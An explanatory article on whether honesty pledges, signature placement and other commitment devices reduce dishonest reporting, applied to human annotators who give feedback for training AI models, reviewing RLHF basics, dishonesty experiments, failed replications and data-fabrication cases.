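# Do honesty pledges and commitment devices make human feedback more truthful?

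## What could a promise of honesty change in human feedback?

Human feedback means the judgements people give on the output of AI models, which developers use to train and test those models. Much of it comes from annotators, people paid to judge, label or write material. When an annotator reports that one answer is better than another, or that an attack on a model succeeded, the developer often has to take the report on trust. Psychologists, economists and survey researchers face the same problem with tax forms, questionnaires and laboratory games. They have tried simple remedies, such as a promise to tell the truth, a signature, a reminder about honesty, or a trick question that catches people who are not reading. Some of these remedies became famous and then failed when other researchers repeated the experiments. Most of the experiments had nothing to do with AI, so it also matters how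 closely an annotator's situation resembles the participants'.

### How a judgement ends up in a model

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, first learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of text. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, notes that a model trained only this way tends to reproduce whatever the text contained, including harmful and biased speech. The main correction is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Coyne breaks into four steps. First, annotators rank several possible answers to a prompt. If more than one annotator ranks the same answers, the developer combines their rankings, for instance by majority. The developer then trains a reward model on these rankings, which is a separate model that scores any answer by how much people would like it. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model so that its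 answers score higher.

In the simplest version an annotator sees two answers and says which is better. Comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one from scratch, which is the reason that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives for collecting comparisons. The records of these choices are preference data. To turn them into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, as *Users as Annotators* (2025) does. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

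1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Two answers with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. A false choice therefore raises the worse answer's score and lowers the better answer's, and the language model then trains on those scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model as part of the standard method. This penalty limits how far the model moves, but it does not separate true reports from false ones. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train on the preferences directly.

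Giving feedback can involve more than a click. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an article on the news site 404 Media, describes how hundreds of contractors for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, read real users' conversations. They summarise what they think the user wants, then rate and criticise a set of answers. Another person could check what they report at each stage only by doing much of the work again.

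In red-teaming, people try to make a model misbehave by writing hostile prompts, and they record whether the attack worked. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, engages workers through outside platforms. Its *Claude Opus 5 system card* lists "adversarial testing" among their tasks, along with choosing between answers.

Whether a preference is truthful depends on the annotator's role, and Coyne separates three roles that an annotator might have. Annotators may be extending the designers' judgement to new cases, in which case the right answer is whatever the designers would have said. They may be giving evidence about some fact, such as whether an answer is accurate or whether most people would find it offensive. Or they may have authority of their own, as representatives of the public, in which case their choice determines the right answer. For example, an annotator who dislikes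 a company's style guide but marks the answer that fits it has reported correctly if the task is to extend the designers' judgement, but incorrectly if the task is to report personal taste. A promise to "answer truthfully" is therefore vague unless the instructions specify which question the annotator is answering.

### Four kinds of false report

The plainest kind of untruthful feedback is deliberate misreporting, where the annotator knows the true answer and gives a different one. In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) quotes an anonymous contractor, who had worked on models for various companies, as saying they sometimes chose the worst response on purpose to sabotage the training. Money would be a more ordinary motive. A red-teamer who earns a bonus for each successful attack has a reason to report a failed attack as a success.

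Careless responding is answering without reading or thinking, with no intent to deceive. At other times the same contractor gave "zero attention" to the answers and chose at random. That case mixes carelessness with deception, since a person who has decided not to look knows the choice is worthless. A clearer example of carelessness would be a tired annotator who skims half of each answer and clicks the longer one. The two cases look much alike in the data. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025), a paper on removing bad annotators from datasets, finds that researchers disagree on whether a "spammer" must act intentionally or just make little effort.

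Some annotators read carefully and still have no opinion to report. Survey researchers call an answer from someone with no opinion on the question a *non-attitude*. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an annotator who gives wildly different ratings to a routine greeting. A greeting offers little to have an opinion about, but the annotator still has to enter a number.

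The last kind is passing the task to an AI. One contractor on OpenAI projects admitted this to Cox, saying they needed "a little boost", and showed what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of the work. The developer was paying for a report of what a person thought, so an AI's judgement submitted as the contractor's own is a false report, even if the judgement is sensible.

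A promise can only affect choices that people know they are making. Deliberate misreporting is the clearest example, though the motive matters. A promise is best suited to someone who exaggerates a little for a bonus but still wants to feel honest. A saboteur has already decided that the deception is justified, and will probably sign a pledge and deceive anyway. Secretly using an AI is also a knowing breach, so a promise that names the practice might help there too. But a worker may not think it dishonest to run a comment through a translation program or a grammar checker, even though internal instructions that Cox obtained forbid people who review other contractors' work from using either.

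The effect on carelessness is less clear. A promise to read each answer to the end could lead people to make somewhat more effort, but a promise to be honest may not affect someone who never meant to lie. I would expect almost no effect on non-attitudes, where the person has no preference, because a form that offers only A or B gives them no way to say so. I would expect adding a "no preference" option to help more than a pledge.

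A pledge may do less to stop contractors from using AI than one might hope. Mercor, a firm that supplies such contractors, says its contracts strictly prohibit the use of language models, so its workers had in a sense already promised not to use them. Yet a contractor told Cox that firms let people go for AI use "all the time". A pledge would have to add something the contract lacks, perhaps by having workers write or type it themselves right before the task.

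### The devices

Researchers have tried several devices that are easy to confuse, partly because one experiment often combines two of them.

| Device | What the person meets | What the person can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty pledge, or oath | A promise to report truthfully, which the person signs, ticks or copies out before reporting | Only their word |
| Veracity statement | A declaration on a form that its contents are correct, with a line for a signature | Their word, and on official forms sometimes a legal penalty |
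| Commitment request | A survey question: "Will you answer carefully and honestly?" | Only their word |
| Sincerity prime | A text or small task that brings honesty to mind, with no promise | Nothing |
| Attention check | A question with a known right answer, such as "Choose *strongly disagree* on this line" | Their place in the data, sometimes their pay |
| Hard commitment device | A deposit, bonus or account that depends on truthful reporting | Money or access |

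A commitment device binds a person's later choice. Pledges and commitment requests are soft versions, because only a promise is at stake. Mercor's rule of removing anyone it catches using AI is harder, because the worker loses access to paid work.

*Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2023) sets out the usual account of how a soft device works when breaking it carries no penalty. An oath reminds people what the right action is and makes it clear that they are responsible for it, which leaves less room for excuses. People also like to appear consistent, to themselves and to others, and lying just after an oath undermines that. The wording can be very plain. In six of the seven studies it was "I promise that the information I am providing in this study is true", and participants could decline or confirm it by writing their name or pasting in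 their participant number. The researchers add that this sort of commitment involves someone who relies on it, in their case the experimenter. It is harder to say who that someone is when an annotator works through a platform for a firm that supplies a developer.

Researchers use pledges to prevent false answers, and attention checks to detect, after the fact, people whose answers may be worthless and should perhaps be discarded. Checks can also prevent some bad answers, because a worker who expects them may read more carefully. Zickfeld and colleagues used both methods in the same studies, assigning the oath at random and separately excluding people who failed an attention check. Attention checks are also fallible. *Balancing Quality and Variation* points out that genuine annotators sometimes fail them for innocent reasons. A saboteur who reads everything closely will still pass.

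### Measuring lies that nobody can see

Testing whether a pledge reduces lying requires a way to measure lying, but participants behave better than usual if they know somebody can check their answers. The standard solution is the die-roll task, which Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi ran with students in Zurich for *Lies in Disguise* (2008). Each student rolled a die in private and typed in the result of the first roll. Reporting a one to five earned that many Swiss francs, and reporting a six earned nothing. The experimenters stayed out of the room and told students to roll again as often as they liked, supposedly to check that the die was fair, so that the number left showing would not reveal the first roll.

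Such a design can't identify individual lies, but it can reveal lying across the group. If everyone reported honestly, about 16.7% of people would claim each payoff. Of 389 first-time participants, 35.0% claimed five francs and only 6.4% claimed zero. The experimenters used these figures to estimate roughly how many people were honest and how many lied. Presumably nobody lies to earn nothing, so the people who claimed zero were honest and had really rolled a six. Honest people roll a six one time in six, so the honest share is at most six times 6.4%, or about 39%. About 17% of participants should have rolled a five and earned five francs honestly, which leaves an excess of 18 percentage points. Multiplying that excess by 6/5, to include all-out liars who happened to roll a five, gives at most 22% who would claim the maximum whatever they rolled. Many of the rest seem to have lied for less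 than the maximum, since 27.2% claimed four francs, which pays well and looks less suspicious.

Tripling the stakes did not significantly change this pattern, nor did using sealed envelopes to hide even the claims from the experimenters, but practice did. Among 111 people who took part twice, the share claiming the top payoff rose from about 32% to 52%. An annotator may make the same sort of report thousands of times, so results from a single roll could well overstate annotators' honesty.

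In *The Truth About Lies*, Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig later pooled more than 500 experiments on dishonesty. On a scale where each spot pays a dollar, participants in the 129 die-roll tasks claimed an average of $4.24, while honest reports would average $3.50. They also found signs that journals had favoured striking results, and their corrections for this lowered the die-roll figure.

Other tasks let the researcher see who lied. In one form of the matrix task, people look for two numbers in a grid that add up to 10.00, then report how many grids they solved. A hidden code links each person's worksheet to their claim. About 48% of participants in such experiments claimed more than they had earned, though Gerlach and colleagues warn that some may have miscounted. A drawback of this design is that people may lie less if they suspect their claims can be checked.

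Honesty is harder to check in preference data than in either of these cases. An annotator's judgement is as private as a die roll, but a fair die lands on five one time in six, while nobody knows how often sincere annotators would prefer answer A. A difference between annotators who took a pledge and those who did not would show that the pledge had some effect, but researchers need tasks with known answers to tell which group was nearer the truth. Developers therefore mix such tasks, called golden questions, into the annotators' ordinary work.

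### Reading the results

Researchers report the effects of these devices in three units. One is the percentage point, which is the difference between two percentages. If a pledge lowers the share of people claiming the top payoff from 35% to 30%, the effect is five percentage points, even though the share has fallen by a seventh.

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual results spread. In a die-roll experiment with 48 people, *Modulation of incentivized dishonesty by disgust facial expressions* gives an average report of 3.98 against an expected 3.5, with a standard deviation of 0.50, so d is 0.96. The effect is this large partly because each person's result is an average of many rolls, which shrinks the spread. Single rolls of a fair die have a standard deviation of about 1.7, so the same half-point of exaggeration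 would give a d of roughly 0.28.

Zickfeld and colleagues estimated the effect of their oaths as an odds ratio of 0.79. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, and an odds ratio of 1 means no difference between two groups. If 35% of people would claim the top payoff without an oath, a ratio of 0.79 lowers the odds from 0.54 to 0.43, which reduces the share to about 30%. If only 6% would claim it without an oath, the share falls by little more than one percentage point.

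## Why did the best-known findings on signing first and moral reminders fail?

Two famous findings suggested that a small prompt can make people more honest. People lied less on a form when they signed it at the top instead of the bottom, and they cheated less on a test after trying to recall the Ten Commandments. Neither effect appeared when researchers repeated the experiments with far more people, and the research on signing also relied on data that somebody had altered or invented.

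### The case for signing first

Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012), in *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient and Decreases Dishonest Self-reports*, argued that people sign most forms at the wrong moment. Signing draws people's attention to themselves, which should bring their moral standards to mind. But the signature on a tax return usually comes last, when anyone who was going to lie has already done so and has probably found an excuse. They proposed moving the honesty statement and its signature line to the top, and pointed out that witnesses in court swear to tell the truth before they testify.

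Their first experiment used the matrix task with hidden codes, which reveal who lied. 101 students and university employees had five minutes to solve 20 number puzzles, at $1 per puzzle. They then filled in an imitation tax form, on which they reported their earnings and claimed back up to $24 for travel. About a third of them signed a veracity statement at the top of the form, a third signed it at the bottom, and the rest signed nothing. Among those who signed at the top, 37% overstated their score, compared with 79% of those who signed at the bottom and 64% of those who signed nothing. Average travel claims followed the same pattern, at $5.27 for signing at the top, $9.62 for signing at the bottom and $8.45 for not signing.

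A second experiment, with 60 people, again showed less cheating with the signature at the top (37% against 63%). It also tested the explanation. After the tax form, participants completed word fragments such as "--RAL", which could become "moral" or "coral". Those who had signed first formed an average of 1.40 ethical words out of a possible three, compared with 0.87 for the others.

The third study tested the idea at a car insurer, whose customers had to report their odometer readings. Customers had a motive to report low numbers because less driving means a cheaper premium. The form included the sentence "I promise that the information I am providing is true", nearly the same words that Zickfeld and colleagues later used as their oath. Half the customers signed at the top and half at the bottom. Across 13,488 forms, those who signed at the top reported driving 2,428 more miles per car,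 a difference of about 10%. Because most forms already have a signature line, Shu and colleagues wrote that the change "seems costly not to implement".

Governments tried to implement signing first. Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, describe three field trials, only one of which tested the claim itself. In that trial, a local authority in the United Kingdom compared a statement and signature at the top with the same at the bottom, and found no significant difference. A trial in Guatemala added a signature prompt in a pop-up window before the tax form, but every form kept its usual signature box at the end. The prompt did not increase tax collection. The one reported success was in the United States, where vendors declared higher median sales to the government on a form with a signature prompt at the top.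 The comparison form had no signature prompt at all, so the result could not show that position mattered. Whillans had also worked with a local government that spent $15,000 in labour and six months trying to make the change.

### Six attempts to find the effect again

Ariella Kristal, Whillans and Max Bazerman, one of the 2012 authors, wanted to reduce cheating online and assumed that signing first was an effect they could build on. When they kept finding no effect, they invited the rest of the 2012 team to help them repeat the original first experiment, leaving out only the group that signed nothing. The table gives the effect of signing first, compared with signing last, as Cohen's d. Negative values mean that people who signed first appeared to cheat less.

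| Study | Participants | What they reported | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, experiment 1 | 101 students and employees | Puzzles solved | −1.05 |
| 2012, experiment 2 | 60 students and employees | Puzzles solved | −0.53 |
| 2012, experiment 3 | 13,488 insurance customers | Odometer readings | −0.20 |
| 2020, study 1 | 444 people in a laboratory | Dice rolls | 0.11 |
| 2020, study 2 | 408 people in a laboratory | Anagrams solved | −0.01 |
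| 2020, study 3 | 442 online workers | Anagrams solved | 0.05 |
| 2020, study 4 | 743 online workers | Anagrams solved | −0.05 |
| 2020, study 5 | 2,522 new online workers | Anagrams solved | 0.01 |
| 2020, study 6 (direct repeat) | 1,235 people in laboratories | Puzzles solved | −0.04 |

In the dice study, people rolled a 12-sided die twice and earned one raffle entry per point. Honest totals would average 13. People asked to sign first averaged 14.76 and the rest averaged 14.48, so both groups inflated their totals a little. The anagram studies included scrambled words with no solution, so anyone who claimed to have solved more words than could be solved had to be lying.

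A study that finds no difference is weak evidence against an effect if it was too small to detect one. Kristal and colleagues preregistered the sixth study, committing to their methods and analysis before collecting the data, and recruited enough people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.10 standard deviations, about a tenth of the original effect. The two groups differed by 0.07 standard deviations in how many people cheated, 0.04 in how much they cheated and 0.06 in the expenses they claimed, and chance could easily explain all three differences.

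They also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the results. Here a factor of 10 would mean that the results were ten times as probable if the position of the signature made no difference as they were if it did. The factors ranged from 6.25 to 20 in the four anagram studies and from 7.7 to 12.5 in the direct repeat. A Bayes factor depends on the effect size assumed under the rival hypothesis. The researchers assumed large effects, in line with the 2012 paper, so the test is less good at ruling out tiny ones. But a further analysis that combined all six studies gave an 88% probability that the true d lies between −0.1 and 0.1, a range of effects too small to matter much in practice.

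Kristal and colleagues tested signing first in a range of settings and found none in which it worked. They tried typed and handwritten reports, written and spoken instructions, stakes from ten cents an answer to about $40 in total, and both ordinary study forms and an official-looking tax form. Signing first also failed whether cheating was less or more common, with rates from 23% to 56% in the comparison groups. The most relevant results for human feedback are probably those from the 3,707 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Like many annotators, they worked online for small sums and reported to somebody they would never meet. Signing first with a trackpad made no difference to what they claimed.

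### The invented mileage

The insurance study was much larger than any of these experiments, and nobody had repeated it. But when the 2020 team went back to the study's data, they noticed that the two groups had been different before the study began. The insurer had an earlier odometer reading for each car. Those readings averaged 75,035 miles for customers who would sign at the bottom and 59,693 for those who would sign at the top, a gap of about 15,300 miles. If the company had assigned the forms at random to so many customers, chance would seldom have produced a gap of more than about 1,700 miles.

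The team suspected that the random assignment had failed, in which case the groups might simply have driven different amounts. They posted the data online, and anonymous researchers downloaded them and found evidence that they were fabricated. Data Colada, a blog by Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joseph Simmons, published that evidence in August 2021.

Most people drive a moderate amount, and few drive very little or a great deal. In this file, every distance from 0 to 50,000 miles was about equally common, and none was longer. For the first car on each policy, 1,339 customers had driven between 45,000 and 50,000 miles. A spreadsheet's random number generator would produce this pattern with its limit set at 50,000. People also tend to round large numbers when they write them down, and many of the earlier readings ended in 00 or 000. In the later readings, those endings were no more common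 than any others.

The earlier readings had problems too. For the first car, 6,744 readings were in the font Calibri and 6,744 were in Cambria. Customers with Calibri readings seemed to have Cambria twins with slightly higher mileage, by less than 1,000 miles. All 22 Calibri customers with four cars had a twin who matched them in this way on every car. Someone had apparently copied half the dataset and added a small random number to each reading to hide the duplication. The authors retracted the paper in September 2021.

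Data Colada concluded that it could not tell from the file who had fabricated the data. Dan Ariely, the only author in contact with the insurer, The Hartford, said that the numbers came from the company. The Hartford disputed this in 2023, saying that it had sent him data on only about 3,700 policies and that somebody had then altered the data and added invented entries (Fountain, *Did an honesty researcher fabricate data?*, 2023). Removing the duplicates would still leave 6,744 customers, so duplication alone can't explain the difference. Ariely denies falsifying anything and says that his involvement was limited to getting the file. However, Data Colada reports emails from the time of the analysis in which his co-author Nina Mazar noted that the effect ran in the wrong direction, and Ariely replied that he had accidentally switched the labels of the two groups while preparing the file for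 her. In September 2026 a journal retracted a separate paper of his, on procrastination, after Data Colada found anomalies in its data. He said that surviving records and his memory were not enough to explain them (ynet, *Influential Dan Ariely study retracted after researchers flag possible data manipulation*, 2026).

### Altered rows in the first experiment

The first laboratory experiment had a different problem, involving a different author. Uri, Joe and Leif (2023), in *Data Falsificada (Part 1)*, found eight rows in the experiment's spreadsheet that were duplicated or out of order. Those eight rows alone showed a very large effect in the predicted direction. Excel keeps a hidden list of the order in which it calculates formulas, which doesn't change when someone moves a row. The list indicated that somebody had moved several participants from one group to another by hand.

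Francesca Gino was the only author who handled the collection and analysis of that data. *Metadata Falsificada* (Simonsohn, 2026) describes a forensic report that Harvard, her employer, later filed in court. A research assistant had emailed Gino the finished data, with 98 participants, on a Friday afternoon in July 2010. By Sunday afternoon, Gino had sent her co-authors results from a version with 101 participants and many changed values. Data Colada analysed court exhibits and found a stronger effect in the published data than in the assistant's file. Harvard told the journal that the study was "invalid due to alteration of the data", according to The Harvard Crimson.

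Gino has sworn that the allegations of fabrication are false. Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025. In November 2026 a federal judge ruled for Harvard on all eight claims in her lawsuit, but stressed that he was not deciding whether she had committed misconduct (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*). She then asked him to reconsider his ruling on one claim. Harvard's defamation counterclaim against her was still pending at the end of November (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*).

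Gino and Ariely also co-wrote the 2020 paper, but Kristal collected the data for all six studies and holds the raw files, according to a statement by Mazar on Many Co-Authors, a site that records who handled the data in Gino's joint papers. The result also went against a finding that five of the paper's seven authors had published earlier. The evidence that signing first fails therefore doesn't depend on who altered the earlier data.

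### The Ten Commandments

The other famous experiment tested a moral reminder instead of a promise. In *The Dishonesty of Honest People* (2008), Mazar, Amir and Ariely proposed that many people cheat, but only as much as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest. A reminder of morality should make it harder to do both. They asked 229 people to write down either as many of the Ten Commandments as they could remember or ten books they had read in high school. Everyone then worked on 20 number puzzles. Two randomly chosen participants would receive $10 for each puzzle they said they had solved.

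Half the participants tore out the puzzle page and kept it, so nobody could check their claims. In this group, people who had listed books claimed to have solved 4.22 puzzles on average, and people who had listed commandments claimed 2.77. The other half handed in their puzzles and averaged about 3.1 whichever list they had written. Listing commandments seemed to have eliminated cheating. By 2018 the paper had more than 1,600 citations, and its result had helped support policy recommendations to President Obama.

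Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018), in *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, repeated the experiment in 25 laboratories across 13 countries. The laboratories followed a protocol that the original authors had approved, and tested students in rooms of at least 50 people to keep them anonymous. The main analysis covered 4,674 students in the 19 laboratories that met the conditions for inclusion. Where cheating was possible, students who had recalled the commandments claimed to have solved an average of 0.11 more puzzles than those who had recalled books. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.09 to 0.31, which is consistent with no effect and excludes a reduction as large as the original 1.45. No laboratory found a statistically clear reduction. The results varied between laboratories no more than chance would predict, and were not significantly related to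 how religious the students were.

The students hardly cheated, however, so a reminder had little cheating to reduce. Among those who had listed books, students who could cheat claimed only 0.15 more puzzles than those who could not, compared with 1.16 more in 2008. The replication is strong evidence that the original result does not recur under similar conditions, but it is a weaker test of whether moral reminders work on people who cheat a lot. The direct repeat of the signing experiment doesn't have this problem, since more than half of its comparison group cheated.

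### Both groups signed

The signing replications compared people who signed before reporting with people who signed afterwards, so they do not show that promises of honesty are useless. Suppose that 60% of people cheat when they have nothing to sign, and 50% cheat when there is a signature line anywhere on the form. Signing would reduce cheating, but comparing signatures at the top with signatures at the bottom would show no difference, just as it would if signing did nothing.

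Signing at the bottom could plausibly have some effect. The 2012 tax form fitted on a single page so that participants would know from the start that they had to sign it, and someone who can see the signature line while deciding what to claim may already feel bound by it. But Shu and colleagues believed that signing at the end comes too late to help. If they were right, the replications are evidence that signing at the top doesn't help either, since it did no better than signing at the bottom.

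Kristal and colleagues say they are making no claim about oaths, honour codes or honesty statements in general. Their evidence on that question was limited and mixed. In their dice study, the reports of a group that signed nothing did not differ detectably from those of the other groups. But in an unpublished experiment by the 2012 authors, people who signed first were more honest than people who saw no statement. *When We’re Wrong, It’s Our Responsibility as Scientists to Say So*, published in Scientific American, advised policymakers to stop moving signatures to the top of forms, but suggested that other methods, such as public commitments, might still work.

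If annotators already sign an honesty declaration at the end of each batch, a developer has no good reason to move it to the start. Experiments that compare a pledge with no pledge can show whether the declaration is worth having at all.

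## Does promising to be honest reduce lying for money?

Promising to be honest usually reduces lying for money, but not by much. In the largest experiment to compare a promise with no promise, about 31% of people lied without a promise and about 25% lied after taking an oath. With the most effective wording of the oath, 18.5% lied. Other careful experiments found no effect, and in one study of university exams, a declaration of honesty may have led to more cheating.

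### Twenty-one oaths in one tax game

*Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024) reports a megastudy, a large experiment that tests many remedies on the same task. In an online game, 21,506 participants in the United Kingdom and the United States sorted numbers into odd and even against the clock. They earned a penny for every second left over, 49 pence on average. Then they reported their income and paid 35% of the reported amount as tax, which went to the Red Cross. Nobody audited the reports, so a player who earned £1.00 could keep the whole pound by reporting nothing, instead of the 65 pence left after an honest report. The computer had recorded everyone's true income, so the researchers could see who lied and by how much.

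The project brought together 44 researchers, who suggested 98 oaths. After removing duplicates, they rated 63 and kept 20, including one written by ChatGPT. They also added a plain baseline oath, "I hereby declare that I will provide honest information in this study". Roughly 1,000 people took each oath, and another 953 took none. Participants could continue without committing to the oath, but only about 2% did.

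The study's preprint, *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (2024), has the results for every wording, and the table shows some of them. The last column shows what the researchers call tax compliance, the percentage of true income that people reported.

| What the oath said or added | People who lied | Income reported |
|---|---|---|
| No oath | 31.3% | 82.3% |
| Baseline oath | 27.5% | 85.0% |
| Honest "when reporting my final income from the sorting task" | 18.5% | 89.7% |
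| Misreporting "is forbidden in this study" | 21.5% | 89.4% |
| Lying means less money for the Red Cross | 22.2% | 88.5% |
| Lying is "a fraudulent way of getting money I do not deserve" | 22.2% | 88.2% |
| 89% of people in similar studies were honest | 23.4% | 86.7% |
| "I am an honest person" | 27.8% | 84.7% |
| "I hereby swear upon my honor" | 28.1% | 84.5% |
| "To earn the trust of my fellow citizens" | 28.8% | 82.7% |

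Ten of the 21 oaths raised tax compliance by more than chance could easily explain, even after accounting for the number of oaths tested. The gains ranged from 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. These estimates come from the researchers' statistical model, so the largest is slightly higher than the difference between the raw averages in the table. The best result out of 21 is usually partly due to luck, and correcting for this lowers the 8.5-point estimate to 7.4 points.

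The most effective oaths made it clear what counted as lying. The best one differed from the baseline oath only in replacing "in this study" with the name of the exact report that people were about to make. Grander language did little, as people who swore on their honour lied about as often as people who took the baseline oath, and people who swore to earn their fellow citizens' trust lied almost as often as people who took no oath. In Scientific American's *Making a Pledge Can Encourage Honest Behavior*, the behavioural economist Shaul Shalvi, who took no part in the study, said that "when you want people to follow their promises, it's good to be clear".

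No oath did significantly better than the baseline oath on tax compliance once the researchers corrected for making 20 comparisons. But the averages for the 21 oaths differ more than chance alone would explain, and the drop in liars from 27.5% with the baseline oath to 18.5% with the winning oath is large for groups of nearly 1,000. Clear wording probably helps, but the exact ranking of the oaths could easily change in a repeat.

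Half of the people who took an oath ticked a box, and the other half retyped the text from a picture so that they could not paste it. On average, the method made almost no difference, with people reporting 85.8% of their income after ticking and 86.7% after retyping. Retyping did seem to matter for the most effective oath, which raised compliance by 12.6 points when retyped and 5.0 when ticked. An oath about personal responsibility showed a similar gap. But the researchers found no general sign that the effect of retyping depended on the wording, and with 21 oaths, a couple of large gaps could occur by chance.

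Timing mattered a little more. People who took the oath just before reporting declared 87.4% of their income, compared with 85.0% for those who took it before the sorting task. The difference is statistically clear, but smaller than the roughly five points that Zickfeld and colleagues had set as the smallest effect worth caring about. People who took no oath declared 82.3%, so a delay of a few minutes between oath and report seems to have roughly halved the oath's benefit.

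Several groups were asked to forecast the results, but none picked the most effective oath, and their average forecasts correlated only weakly with the actual gains. The correlation, which would be 1 for a perfect forecast of the relative gains and 0 for a useless one, was 0.07 for the researchers who designed the study, 0.17 for other behavioural scientists and 0.18 for laypeople. The designers were better than laypeople at predicting the size of the gains, missing by 3.5 points on average compared with 8.8. Random noise in the results only partly explains the weak correlations, because it accounts for less than a third of the variation between the oaths. A company that lets a few experts choose the wording of a pledge is therefore more or less guessing, and would do better to test several versions.

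### How large is the effect in other experiments?

Earlier research had suggested a larger effect. *Committed (dis)honesty* (2024), a meta-analysis that pools many experiments, puts the average effect of honesty oaths and pledges at 0.27 (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.36), measured in Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d with a small adjustment for small samples. In the megastudy, the average effect was only 0.09, and the best oath reached 0.20. Publication bias, the tendency of journals to print experiments that found an effect, probably explains some of the gap. According to Zickfeld and colleagues, the strictest correction for this bias lowers the pooled figure to 0.14. If 31% of people would lie without an oath, an effect of 0.27 would reduce that to about 22%, and an effect of 0.14 to about 26%.

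In seven preregistered studies published in 2023, Zickfeld and colleagues found an odds ratio of 0.79, which corresponds to a d of 0.13 and is close to the corrected figure. The 7,566 participants lived in the United Kingdom, the United States and Mexico, and could lie about die rolls or about which of six shapes they had secretly picked.

In one of the seven studies, the sixth, people who took the oath claimed slightly more than people who did not, averaging 4.69 against 4.64 on a six-point scale. The estimate was imprecise because the comparison involved only 428 people who made one report each, and the seven results varied no more than would be expected by chance. The researchers stopped the study at half the size they had allowed for because the effects looked tiny or reversed. They still published it, so the pooled result includes their least favourable study.

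In *Making a promise increases the moral cost of lying*, Ekström, Bjorvatn and colleagues (2025) found a larger effect with a much larger prize. They ran three experiments with 7,200 people in representative samples from Norway and the United States. Each person thought of a number from one to six, rolled a die, and could win $100 if the two matched (Folkestad, 2025, *Imagine you could lie for $100*). Nobody else knew what number they had thought of. If everyone were honest, about 17% would claim a match. If 28% were willing to lie whenever they missed, about 40% would claim one.

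Urban (2025) reports in *Why a Simple Promise Makes People More Honest* that roughly 28% of people who made no promise lied. Promising to report truthfully reduced that share by seven percentage points, or a quarter. The effect was equally strong in both countries. The prize was hundreds of times what a typical liar saved in the tax game, so promises evidently also work when more money is at stake.

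The promise reduced lying only if people actively made it. When the researchers selected the answer "Yes" in advance, people lied as much as if nobody had asked them to promise. Telling participants that the researchers trusted them had no effect on lying, with or without a promise.

In *Honesty pledges*, Peer, Mazar and colleagues (2023) compared different ways of making a pledge. In their first study, 876 people did an online version of the matrix task, the number puzzle from the signing experiments. They had 20 seconds per grid and earned 10 pence for every solution they said they had found, except for a comparison group whose answers the researchers checked. The pledge was a specific promise to claim a solution only after checking that the two numbers added up to 10. People who only read the pledge and agreed to it cheated about as much as people who saw no pledge, but people who copied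 it out letter by letter cheated less. In a second study, signing with a first name or initials worked about as well as copying.

Peer and colleagues also tested how long a pledge's effect lasts, using two tasks separated by a short delay. Copying the pledge had a more lasting effect than reading it, and asking people to repeat the pledge helped stop the effect from declining. These studies tested nothing close to the situation of an annotator who signs a declaration on joining a project and then works for months.

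Ariely and Mazar, whose earlier papers on signing and on the Ten Commandments did not hold up, co-authored both *Honesty pledges* and the megastudy. The data for these two papers are public, and Zickfeld ran the megastudy's experiment and analysed the results.

### Declarations that changed nothing

Cagala, Glogowsky and colleagues (2024), in *Commitment requests do not affect truth-telling in laboratory and online experiments*, tested declarations like those that universities and employers ask people to sign. The participants, 510 in laboratories and 323 online, came from the subject pools of German universities. Some signed nothing, and others signed the sentence "I hereby acknowledge the principles of ethically sound behavior." A third group declared that they would not violate the rules in the instructions, on a form with a warning that violators could lose their place in future experiments.

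The signing came at the very start. Participants then answered a 15-minute survey about German inheritance tax before they got a chance to cheat. A computer drew a number from one to six for each participant, who was supposed to enter it. Entering a five paid €5, and any other number paid nothing.

The 691 participants who drew some other number could gain by lying. Among those who had signed nothing, 32.5% lied, compared with 31.1% of those who had acknowledged ethical principles and 31.3% of those who had promised to follow the rules. Cagala and colleagues found no clear difference in the laboratory or online.

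These results are good evidence against a large effect, but they cannot exclude a modest one. For the two declarations together, the 95% confidence interval runs from about nine percentage points less cheating to about six points more. That range includes both the seven-point reduction that Ekström and colleagues found and the average reduction in the megastudy. The German study therefore conflicts less with the successful ones than their titles suggest.

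In an earlier study of real exams, three of the same economists asked students to declare that they would not use unauthorised materials, or give or accept unauthorised help. Cagala and colleagues report that the declaration did not reduce cheating and may have backfired. Peer and colleagues describe the same study as estimating more cheating among students who had to sign. The suggested reason is that students had assumed their classmates were honest, and being asked to promise not to cheat may have made them wonder how many others were cheating.

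### When the lie pays somebody else too

An oath seems to reduce lying less when the lie also benefits someone else. In their 2023 studies, Zickfeld and colleagues gave some participants a partner. In most versions, the two split their combined winnings equally, so a lie by either person earned both of them more money. Having a partner did not by itself clearly increase lying (odds ratio 1.08), but it removed most of the oath's benefit. People who had both a partner and an oath lied about as much as people who had neither (odds ratio 0.95, confidence interval 0.86 to 1.06).

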